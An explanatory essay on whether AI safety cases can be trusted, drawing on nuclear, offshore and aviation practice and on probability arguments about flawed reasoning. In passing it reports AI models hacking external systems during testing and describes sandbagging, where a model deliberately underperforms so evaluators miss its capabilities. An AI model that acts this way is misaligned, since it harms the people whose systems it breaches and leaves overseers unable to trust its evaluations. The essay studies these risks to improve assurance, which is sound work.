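# Can AI safety cases be trusted? Error rates in safety assessment and what they imply for AI

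## What a safety case is and how AI developers came to use it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British law requires operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms to produce one, and railways and armed forces have also used versions of it. Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been borrowing the idea, with encouragement from governments. Because a safety case is a piece of reasoning, it can be wrong even when everyone who worked on it was competent and honest. Engineers in the older fields have had decades to learn how that happens, so their record is the natural place to look when judging how far to trust an argument that a new AI model is safe to release.

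*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual three-stage procedure for "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose models. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to build, license or release the system. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it. Then it goes to whoever has to decide, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator. The case must state its objectives (what counts as safe enough), its scope (the conditions under which the argument holds), its arguments and its evidence. Readers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. By contrast, a company can complete a checklist of good practice without explaining why those practices make the system safe.

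An objective can set a numerical limit on risk. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Their sketch also has an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tooling, plus a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

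### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is an assertion about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence consists of the test results, analyses or records that the reasoning relies on. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the rule that links what whoever writes the case knows or assumes to the claim.

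The top claim of a safety case, such as "this model cannot help cyberattackers", is nearly always too broad to test. The author therefore splits it into subclaims, and splits those again, until each is specific enough to support directly with evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this mostly in two ways. Decomposition breaks a claim into its parts. For example, to argue that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, the author argues that none of the identified ways of attacking with it does. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to check. To argue that the model is bad at finding security flaws in real software, the author might show that it fails a set of flaw-finding exercises.

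Each move needs an extra assumption, which Goemans and colleagues write beside the argument as a side-claim. Decomposition works only if the list of parts is complete, and substitution works only if the exercises resemble the real work. These side-claims deserve more suspicion than their place at the edge of the diagram suggests. No test can show that the list of parts is complete, and authors often assume such claims without support or rely on expert opinion.

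A good case also records its defeaters, the specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong. Two notations are common for drawing a safety case. Goal Structuring Notation links goals, strategies and solutions, together with the context, assumptions and justifications they depend on. Claims, Arguments, Evidence uses only the three elements in its name. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* describes this second approach, based on Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra's work at the London consultancy Adelard.

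### From reactors to oil platforms

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Today the holder of a nuclear site licence must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and review it periodically. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to search systematically for hazards, according to *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a reactor core without enough coolant. The operator must identify the significant hazards, estimate their likelihood and consequences, and show, before the risk exists, how it will control them. ONR also wants the operator to point out the case's weak spots and areas of optimism, even though the operator needs the case to succeed.

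The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which destroyed a North Sea production platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended above all that the operator or owner of every offshore installation prepare a safety case and submit it for acceptance to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). According to HSE, the resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Until then, inspectors had enforced one rigid set of rules on all installations, according to the trade article *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). The new regulations required each operator to find the hazards on its own platform and demonstrate that it could work there safely.

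The same reasoning appealed in other sectors. A company that only follows rules may never think hard about its own system. Cullen also chaired the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail collision, where he argued, as ONR reminds its inspectors, that a regime of this kind should keep people actively looking for ways to lower the risk. Most writers on AI safety cases now adapt the definition in the Ministry of Defence's standards. Military aircraft come under a similar regime, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* puts the responsibility on the operator, as the party that understands the system.

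Safety cases have spread, but it is hard to establish whether they have made anyone safer. Buhl and colleagues, who favour them, concede that there is little empirical evidence of their effectiveness. Practitioners mostly believe in them, while critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warn of false assurance.

Regulators certify civil aircraft mainly against prescriptive standards, though writers on AI routinely list aviation beside nuclear power as an industry that relies on safety cases. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* notes that for about two decades, the primary way to get approval for software on commercial airplanes was to comply with a standard called DO-178B. A revised edition, DO-178C, replaced it in 2011. Such a standard sets out what developers must do and produce, such as reviews to check that the software requirements satisfy those of the wider system, but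 gives little explanation of why this yields a safe airplane. According to Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), standards specify essentially only the evidence, and the explicit argument is what's new in an assurance case, the general term for a safety case whose top claim may concern any property, such as security. Holloway and a NASA colleague later tried to supply the missing argument for DO-178C in *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a report for the US aviation regulator.

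Civil aviation uses safety cases mostly on the ground, where air traffic services write them for changes to their equipment and procedures. Studies of these safety cases provide evidence about whether written safety arguments are sound. The safety record of airliners is weak evidence on this question, because it mostly reflects certification against standards and other factors that keep airliners safe.

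### How the idea reached AI

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for arguing that an advanced AI system is safe, citing the use of safety cases in six British industries as precedent. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then argued for using safety cases in company policy and regulation. The same year, the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on safety cases. Its staff co-wrote a template for cyber safety cases with Goemans and colleagues, and later sketched a safety case based on keeping a possibly untrustworthy model under control.

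Developers already had safety frameworks, which are easily confused with safety cases. A framework is a company-wide policy that sets capability thresholds and the precautions that apply above them. A safety case concerns a single system, and it has to justify the thresholds as well as show that the company respected them. By late 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in theirs. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a commitment in Anthropic's policy to develop an "affirmative case" that the company had identified and mitigated the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic has since moved to publishing risk reports. OpenAI did not use the term in the same way, but its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches the "High"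 capability level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Somebody then has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient, and that argument makes up most of a safety case.

OpenAI moved closer to using safety cases in 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that July. In September it still called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in guidelines for one stage of training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced, and described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. Around the end of that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman,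 proposed that every company prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit. They left open how anyone would enforce this, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted.

Lawmakers have turned to related measures. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, California's governor signed two bills in September 2026 that establish a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. The same day, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt national rules that included testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. Those measures would produce evidence and scrutiny, but an offshore operator must also give its regulator a written argument that the regulator can refuse to accept.

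Feakins and colleagues, who work in the British safety-engineering tradition, think AI developers have adopted the name "safety case" but too little of the original practice. In their field, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI developers mostly argue, after training, that tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is fit to fly because of engineering decisions at every stage of its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. It follows that AI developers who cite nuclear power as precedent lose the reason to expect similar results if they don't also adopt its methods. OpenAI's staged reviews partly address the criticism, since they start during training.

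Some of the difference comes from the technology, though. Lee and colleagues observe that the classical approach relies on systems built to a specification, whose behaviour engineers can predict from their parts. AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, often have no agreed standard of correct behaviour to test against, and may build products on another company's model that changes without notice. Even careful engineers who started on the first day would find it hard to write a conventional safety case for such a system.

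### Kinds of AI argument, and a worked example

Most proposals use some version of the four types of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguished:

- Inability: the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with no safeguards in place.
- Control: the model could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it, such as monitoring and restricted access.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm, but will reliably behave well.
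- Deference: AI advisers that have earned credibility judge the system to be safe, and the developer relies on their judgement.

Inability is the simplest, and the template of Goemans and colleagues works it out for cyberattacks. Cut down to its core, it runs as follows. A developer claims that releasing its model does not raise the risk of serious cyberattack, and rests this on three subclaims:

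1. The developer has listed all the routes by which the model could contribute to such an attack.
2. The test tasks represent those routes.
3. The model fails those tasks under strong elicitation, that is, after a serious effort in testing to draw out the most it can do.

Goemans and colleagues describe each route on the list as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In one of their examples, a technically minded non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, performing as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. They suggest testing at least the easiest routes, since a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. That inference looks weak, because a model might be useless to a novice and still save an expert weeks on one difficult step. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may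 not know every route that belongs on the list.

No list of attacks can include kinds that nobody has seen, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release, with plans to revise the case and to take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could arrive faster than the response, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence to the claim of no novel risk without an argument connecting the two. Their objection has merit, because a promise to watch for new attacks is some reason to expect the developer to notice one, but much less reason to think that none will come.

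The test tasks in the template are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string. They are easy to score because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. To interpret the score, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search to help. But volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. Commercial pressure could also tempt evaluators to pick tasks that the model does badly.

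Strong elicitation means giving the model tools, software that lets it work through a problem in steps, and further training on relevant examples, until more effort brings little improvement. It can fall short because the evaluators did too little, because a hostile state has better training examples than they do, or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

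The conclusion depends on all three subclaims. If the tasks do not represent the routes, the model's failure on every task is no evidence about the risk, although the model may still be harmless.

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024, when developers relied largely on inability arguments. Developers can no longer make that argument about cyberattacks for some of the strongest models. The Business Times reported that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four instances of its models hacking external systems during testing, and that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. Developers of such models have to argue from control or trustworthiness, and the sandboxes, monitors and alignment checks in OpenAI's November account could support both kinds of argument. The cyber example is still useful because its weak points recur in these harder arguments. A claim that safeguards will hold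 also requires a complete list of the ways around them and tests that resemble a real attempt.

The template treats each claim as simply true once the evidence has been provided. Goemans and colleagues recognise that a real developer would be more sure of some claims than others, and suggest attaching a probability to each claim and carrying these probabilities up to the top-level claim.

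## How the chance of a flawed argument limits what a safety case can show

Calculating confidence in a safety case's top claim from the probabilities of its parts gives discouraging results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small part of the cyber template, which relies on monitoring after release. This part supports the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Seven components need a probability: three subclaims (about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and withdrawing the model), a side-claim for each, and a side-claim about how the three fit together. If all seven must hold and they fail independently, confidence in the whole is the product of their probabilities. Each component then needs a probability of about 99.3% for confidence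 in the top claim to reach 95%. With illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three subclaims, confidence in the top claim was about 20%.

This is partly an artefact of the method. As Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, an author who states more assumptions has more probabilities to multiply, and so gets a lower total than one who leaves them unstated. Still, it is hard to see what evidence would justify 99.3% confidence that a company will notice a new type of attack within a day, and a full safety case contains many more claims like it. The chance that its argument is flawed is therefore probably at least several percent, which is often far larger than the risk it claims.

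### Combining the claimed risk with the chance of error

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to combine a risk estimate with the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument cannot fully allow for the possibility that it is mistaken, because that would take a second argument about the first. A decision-maker needs the overall probability of catastrophe, whether or not the argument is sound.

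Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the argument is sound. ¬A then means that it is unsound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that never overlap, with a sound argument or with an unsound one. The first has probability P(X|A)P(A), the second P(X|¬A)P(¬A), and the total is their sum:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

In their example, Ord and colleagues assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is unsound and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. The first term stays at about one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The total would still be about one in a million if the report called the catastrophe impossible,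 because that would only reduce the first term to zero.

Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed matters mainly when the claimed risk is small and the possible harm is large. An error term of one in 100,000 raises a claimed risk of 10% to about 10.001%, but it doubles a claimed risk of 0.001%. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, unlike the same extra chance of a house fire. Safety cases about catastrophic misuse of AI meet both conditions, because they involve small claimed probabilities of very large harm.

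### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish doubt about the model from doubt about the numbers fed into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude because it leaves out failures of background theory and unnoticed mistakes. They instead split A into three conditions: the theory is adequate, the model derived from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, for instance, an astronomer takes Newtonian mechanics or general relativity as the theory, builds a model from the observed positions, speeds and masses, and calculates an answer. "Adequate" means good enough for the required precision, so Newtonian mechanics can be adequate even though it isn't strictly true.

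With T, M and C for the three conditions, and on the assumption that slips in calculation occur independently of the other two, the chance of a sound argument is:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Each factor has failed before. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, so the device yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two connected pieces of software used different units, one imperial and the other metric.

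In the cyber example, the calculation is simple because it mostly involves counting how many capture-the-flag exercises the AI has solved. That the list of attack routes is complete and that the exercises resemble real attacks are both modelling assumptions. The theory is limited, since no established science relates a score on isolated exercises to the damage an attacker could do with the AI's help.

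### What the known error rates count

Ord and colleagues offered four error rates from other fields as rough guides to the size of P(¬A) in practice. For the first, *How many scientific papers should be retracted?* (Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, 2007) used a statistical model to estimate the retraction rate if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do. For the second, García-Berthou and Alcaraz recalculated published p-values, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if only chance were involved, in *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*. The other two come from studies of hospital drug doses and audits of spreadsheets. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* and *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* have since reported larger counts of misreported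 statistics and retractions, respectively.

| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers among biomedical papers | 0.006% actual; 0.1–1% estimated under top-tier scrutiny | Cokol and colleagues |
| Retracted papers among those in the PubMed database, 1999–2022 | 0.06% | *Characteristics of retracted research papers* |
| Wrong doses among drugs given in hospitals | 1–2% | Ord and colleagues |
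| Mismatched results among statistical results in *Nature* and the *BMJ* | 11.6% and 11.1% | García-Berthou and Alcaraz |
| Papers in the same sample with at least one mismatch | 38% and 25% | García-Berthou and Alcaraz |
| Mismatched p-values in psychology | 9.7% | *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors* |
| Psychology articles with at least one mismatch | 49.6% | *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors* |
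| Spreadsheets in real use with errors | 88% | Ord and colleagues |

None of these figures measures how often safety cases are wrong. They are error rates per paper, dose, result or spreadsheet, and a single spreadsheet may hold thousands of formulas. The choice of unit makes a large difference in the psychology data, where 9.7% of p-values were mismatched and 49.6% of articles had at least one mismatch. The rates drop to 1.4% and 12.9% if one counts only mismatches that could change whether a result is statistically significant.

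Most of the errors were also harmless. In the sample from *Nature* and the *BMJ*, only one of the 27 mismatches that García-Berthou and Alcaraz could assess would have changed a result from significant to nonsignificant. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, noted that three of the 21 mismatches in *Nature* came from a single table, which gave 0.001 where it presumably should have given "less than 0.001". Jeng also found a worse mistake in García-Berthou and Alcaraz's own paper. Their other main finding, about the last digits of published numbers, relied on an invalid test and disappeared under a correct one. The paper was widely discussed, yet the mistake had gone unnoticed for two years. A safety case can likewise be sound despite many small numerical errors, or fail because of one false assumption even when its arithmetic is correct.

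Retractions come closest to what the formula requires, because each one concerns a whole argument with a serious defect. But the retraction rate could understate honest error, because journals retract a paper only after somebody has noticed the flaw, or overstate it, because many retractions have other causes, including fraud, which Ord and colleagues set aside. They cited a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to unintentional error. Later counts give error a much smaller share. Fang and colleagues' 2012 review of 2,047 retractions, quoted in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, attributes 21.3% to error and 67.4% to misconduct. *Retractions in Rheumatology*, a 2026 study of 381 papers, attributes 14.9% to data errors without misconduct.

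If only about a fifth of retractions reflect honest error, the estimate of 0.1–1% falls to about 0.02–0.2%. The tenfold rise in the raw retraction rate may also reflect fraud, and more people looking for it, rather more than careless reasoning. But it isn't clear that misconduct should be excluded when the company making the argument has a product to sell.

The other three rates concern calculation or transcription. Ord and colleagues infer from the hospital figures that an error chance of one in a thousand per simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable" for risk assessors, who have more time to check than nurses. This is a sensible guess, but it is little help in estimating how often a safety case misses an attack route or relies on an unrepresentative test. For an AI safety case, where most of the doubt lies in the model, P(¬A) could be far higher than an estimate based on arithmetic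 slips.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their approach to whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, a question physicists had already studied carefully. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Moon and the stars have survived. A key analysis in the collider's safety report put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

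Reaching that number took around 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The risk from a possible error then outweighs the estimate unless the risk given an error is below about one in 1.5 million.

The argument did contain a flaw, which the experts at the time missed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held, and by a wider margin.

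Most of the worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, was about microscopic black holes. Physicists had mostly assumed that these would evaporate at once, until some proposed using colliders to test whether black holes evaporate at all. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that the collider was safe. First, several theories predict that the black holes would decay rapidly. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. Third, if both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars would show that such black holes either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or do not exist.

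Ord and colleagues praise this structure but do not think it settles whether the collider is safe. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance that the safety argument is unsound is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument must be below 0.15%, and they see no substantive argument for a figure that low.

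A physicist could fairly reply that one in 10,000 is too high a chance of failure when three separate arguments would all have to fail, and that a failed proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues claim only that nobody had estimated the quantities on which the answer depends, not that the collider was dangerous, and that seems right. The weak point is P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because the physics offers almost no guidance on it.

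### The cyber example in numbers

AI developers have to supply the same quantities. The cyber example has three subclaims, about the list of attack routes, the test tasks and the model's failure on them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the support for each subclaim is sound with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The developer claims a 1 in 10,000 risk that the release leads to a serious attack within a year, but the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument is unsound.

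The whole argument is sound with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, which leaves a chance of about 0.143 that it isn't. The formula then gives:

P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.857 + 0.01 × 0.143 ≈ 0.0015

The overall risk is about 15 times the claimed one, and 94% of it comes from the second term. Changing one input at a time shows where further work would pay off:

| Change to the starting values | Overall risk |
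|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 |
| Claimed risk of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 |
| Each subclaim sound with probability 0.99 instead of 0.95 | 0.0004 |
| Risk if unsound of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 | 0.0002 |
| Risk if unsound of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100 | 0.0143 |

Reducing the claimed risk tenfold, which might take months of extra testing, barely changes the overall risk. Better-supported subclaims help a great deal. But the risk if the argument is unsound matters most, because it can vary the most and the safety case helps least in estimating it. The overall risk would rise only to 0.01 if the argument were certain to be unsound, but to 0.14 if an unsound argument made a serious attack certain.

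The developer also can't take the missing number from an inability argument. If that argument fails, the model is stronger than the developer thought, and the risk depends on other barriers, such as safeguards that nobody designed for a dangerous model. Some of the strongest models have already broken into outside systems during testing, so the developer would have to justify a low value for them separately.

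Assuming that the subclaims are independent changes the result comparatively little. Barrett and colleagues point out that several subclaims often depend on the same team, budget and research insights, so their errors may occur together. If each of the three subclaims has a 0.95 chance of being true, the chance that at least one fails is between 0.05, if they always fail together, and 0.15, if they never do. This puts the overall risk between about 0.0006 and 0.0016. Shared errors could still affect other parts of the formula, though. A team that chooses easy tasks under commercial pressure may also elicit the model's capabilities poorly and underestimate what attackers can do, and all three failures together leave a more dangerous model in use than one alone.

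In this formula, for the error term to be no larger than the claimed 1 in 10,000, the argument as a whole must be sound with probability 0.99, and each subclaim with a probability of about 0.997. The smaller the claimed risk, the more likely the argument must be to be sound. Buhl and colleagues' sketch used an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If the risk of such an event given an unsound argument were 1 in 1,000, the safety case could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound to meet this limit. That chance is well below the retraction rate of published biomedical papers under the scrutiny of a top journal.

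### A bound that assumes the worst

If nobody can estimate the risk if a safety argument is unsound, one option is to assume the worst. British engineers came close to this during the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's main protection system relied on software, which was originally required to fail at most 1 in 10,000 times the plant needed it. The experts could not agree that the evidence justified this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted the less demanding figure. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

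Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when that step is valid. An expert has confidence 1−x that the failure probability is at most y, and is unwilling to say more. The most pessimistic beliefs that fit this statement put all of the 1−x at exactly y and all of the remaining doubt x at 1, meaning certain failure. The expert's overall probability of failure is the average of the two:

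y(1−x) + 1·x = x + y − xy

Any other beliefs that fit the statement give a lower number, so the expert can use x + y − xy as a cautious estimate in a wider safety case. This expression is Ord and colleagues' formula with y as the claimed risk and P(X|¬A) set to 1.

Under this bound, the Sizewell experts would have needed 99.91% confidence that the failure probability was no worse than 1 in 10,000 before they could treat it as 1 in 1,000. The bound can never be lower than the doubt x, however small y is, so a 1% doubt rules out any figure better than 1 in 100. In the cyber example, a doubt of 0.143 would give a bound of about 0.143, nearly a hundred times the 0.0015 calculated earlier. The bound overstates the danger in two ways. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, as the collider case showed, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 does not make disaster certain. Bishop and colleagues call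 the result "disappointing" and unlikely to be of practical interest when it rests on prior beliefs alone.

The bound becomes useful once there is a record of successful operation. If an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, the bound starts at about 0.0105. It falls to 0.00085 after 10 demands without a failure, and to 0.00057 after 50. But the tests must be statistically representative of real use, and the tester must recognise every failure. AI developers can rarely meet either condition. Real attackers choose their own targets and methods, so a set of exercises isn't a random sample of what they will try. And if a model deliberately underperforms, the tester sees a clean score and can't recognise the failure.

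After a failed test, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start again and ignore the earlier record, though starting again may seem cautious. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites this result from Littlewood and Wright (1997). A developer who patches each successful attack on a model's safeguards and then reports a clean final round is using the less conservative method.

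Even a perfect record cannot bring the bound below y unless the expert assigns some probability to the software having no faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experimental test of a theory built on that idea. In the theory, compliance with standards gives confidence that software is fault-free, and that confidence supports a conservative prediction of how long it will run without failing. The theory suits a small program with a simple job that engineers can partly verify by mathematical proof. It is hard to imagine anyone claiming that a large language model is fault-free, since users can still provoke it into errors.

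*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends these methods with worst-case bounds for software that can fail through either false positives or false negatives, including cases where the assessor does not know which kind occurred. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* answers the complaint that such bounds are too pessimistic by arguing that they are only as pessimistic as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a regulator who applied the bound literally would reject nearly every AI safety case, including those for harmless models. The bound is therefore more useful as a warning about how much the evidence leaves uncertain than as a decision rule.

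### Could the doubt lower the risk instead?

An unsound argument might overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues accept that this would be a good objection to their approach for risks in general. But it fails for very small risks, because when the claimed probability is close to zero, nearly any other value is higher. When the claimed probability is very high, doubt about the argument should instead lower the estimate.

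Allowing for a flawed argument can lower a risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 only slightly, but can raise it a lot. In the cyber example, if an unsound argument meant no risk, the overall figure would fall by 14%, from 0.0001 to about 0.000086. It can rise more than a thousandfold. The direction also depends on why the developer wrote the safety case. If its argument fails, the reader returns to their earlier estimate of the risk, and if that had obviously been below 1 in 10,000, the developer would hardly have needed the argument. The objection still has some force when a developer has built in generous safety margins throughout, because the conclusion would then still hold despite many possible errors, but those errors do not make the argument unsound.

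Another objection is that any argument might be flawed, including an argument that the first one is sound, so the method seems to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that the doubt doesn't have to be removed completely. The product of P(¬A) and P(X|¬A) only has to be small compared with the stakes, and independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce it. Dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, so the two remote possibilities cancel out.

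That cancellation does not apply to a capable AI model. Attackers already use software to find and exploit flaws, and withholding a model does not create the same danger as releasing it, although withholding it from defenders has drawbacks too. The method also raises the risk estimate even if it is probably wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the original one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still brings the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

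## Errors of reasoning found in published safety arguments

Ord and colleagues took their error rates from scientific papers, drug doses and spreadsheets. Few researchers have counted the mistakes in safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for fallacies, which are common patterns of bad reasoning, in three published safety cases and found some in all three. The study's two reviewers mostly found different fallacies, so it is hard to say how many they both missed.

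### Three safety cases and two reviewers

Greenwell and colleagues had analysed several failed systems, including a low-altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major airline accident, and this work led them to suspect that faulty reasoning was common in safety arguments. They found eight public examples of such arguments, from fields such as rail, car and nuclear engineering, and chose three that readers without specialist knowledge could follow.

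Two of the cases came from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe. The separation case argued that aircraft could safely fly with less vertical distance between them, so that more could use the same airspace. The airspace study was a preliminary look at how to argue that the airspace of all the member states would be safe under a single air traffic system. The remaining case argued that a Swiss rock formation called Opalinus Clay is stable enough to store radioactive waste safely for at least ten million years.

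Two authors read each case separately, marked the reasoning they thought was faulty and noted why. They then compared their marks and agreed on which to keep.

| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced aircraft separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay waste repository | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
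| Whole-airspace traffic management | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The total for the waste case is lower than reviewer A's count because the two reviewers later agreed that A had marked one piece of valid reasoning as an error.

The most common fallacy, with 16 of the 45 marks, was "using the wrong reasons", or offering evidence that has no bearing on the claim. One claim in the separation case, for example, is that there is "sufficient direct evidence" that the flight-crew training design is valid. Three of the four premises for this claim are only that somebody has specified some aspect of the training programme. A bad training programme can be completely specified too, so only the fourth premise supports the claim. An AI developer would make the same mistake by citing its written monitoring policy as evidence that the monitoring works.

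Another ten marks concerned ambiguous or misleading language, and five concerned missing evidence. The waste case gives no evidence for its claim that it treats uncertainties pessimistically. It also relies on an expert panel's choice of scenarios to analyse, but doesn't list the scenarios the panel rejected or give the reasons. Greenwell and colleagues also questioned its assumption that anyone who disturbs the site in the future will have roughly present-day technology, though they admitted that this assumption is hard to avoid.

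In the airspace study, both reviewers found a fallacy of composition, which is the assumption that a whole is safe because its parts are. One of the study's two arguments goes region by region, and neither covers the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighboring regions. Every region could follow its own rules while the airspace as a whole broke them. A cyber safety case that rules out each attack route separately has the same gap if an attacker can combine two routes.

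Some of these errors matter much more than others. The three irrelevant premises about training add no support to the separation case's claim, although the claim would look weaker without them. The missing handovers, however, undermine the airspace study's main claim. Greenwell and colleagues did not grade the fallacies by seriousness, so their counts don't show how many of the three arguments were unsound, which is the number needed for Ord and colleagues' formula.

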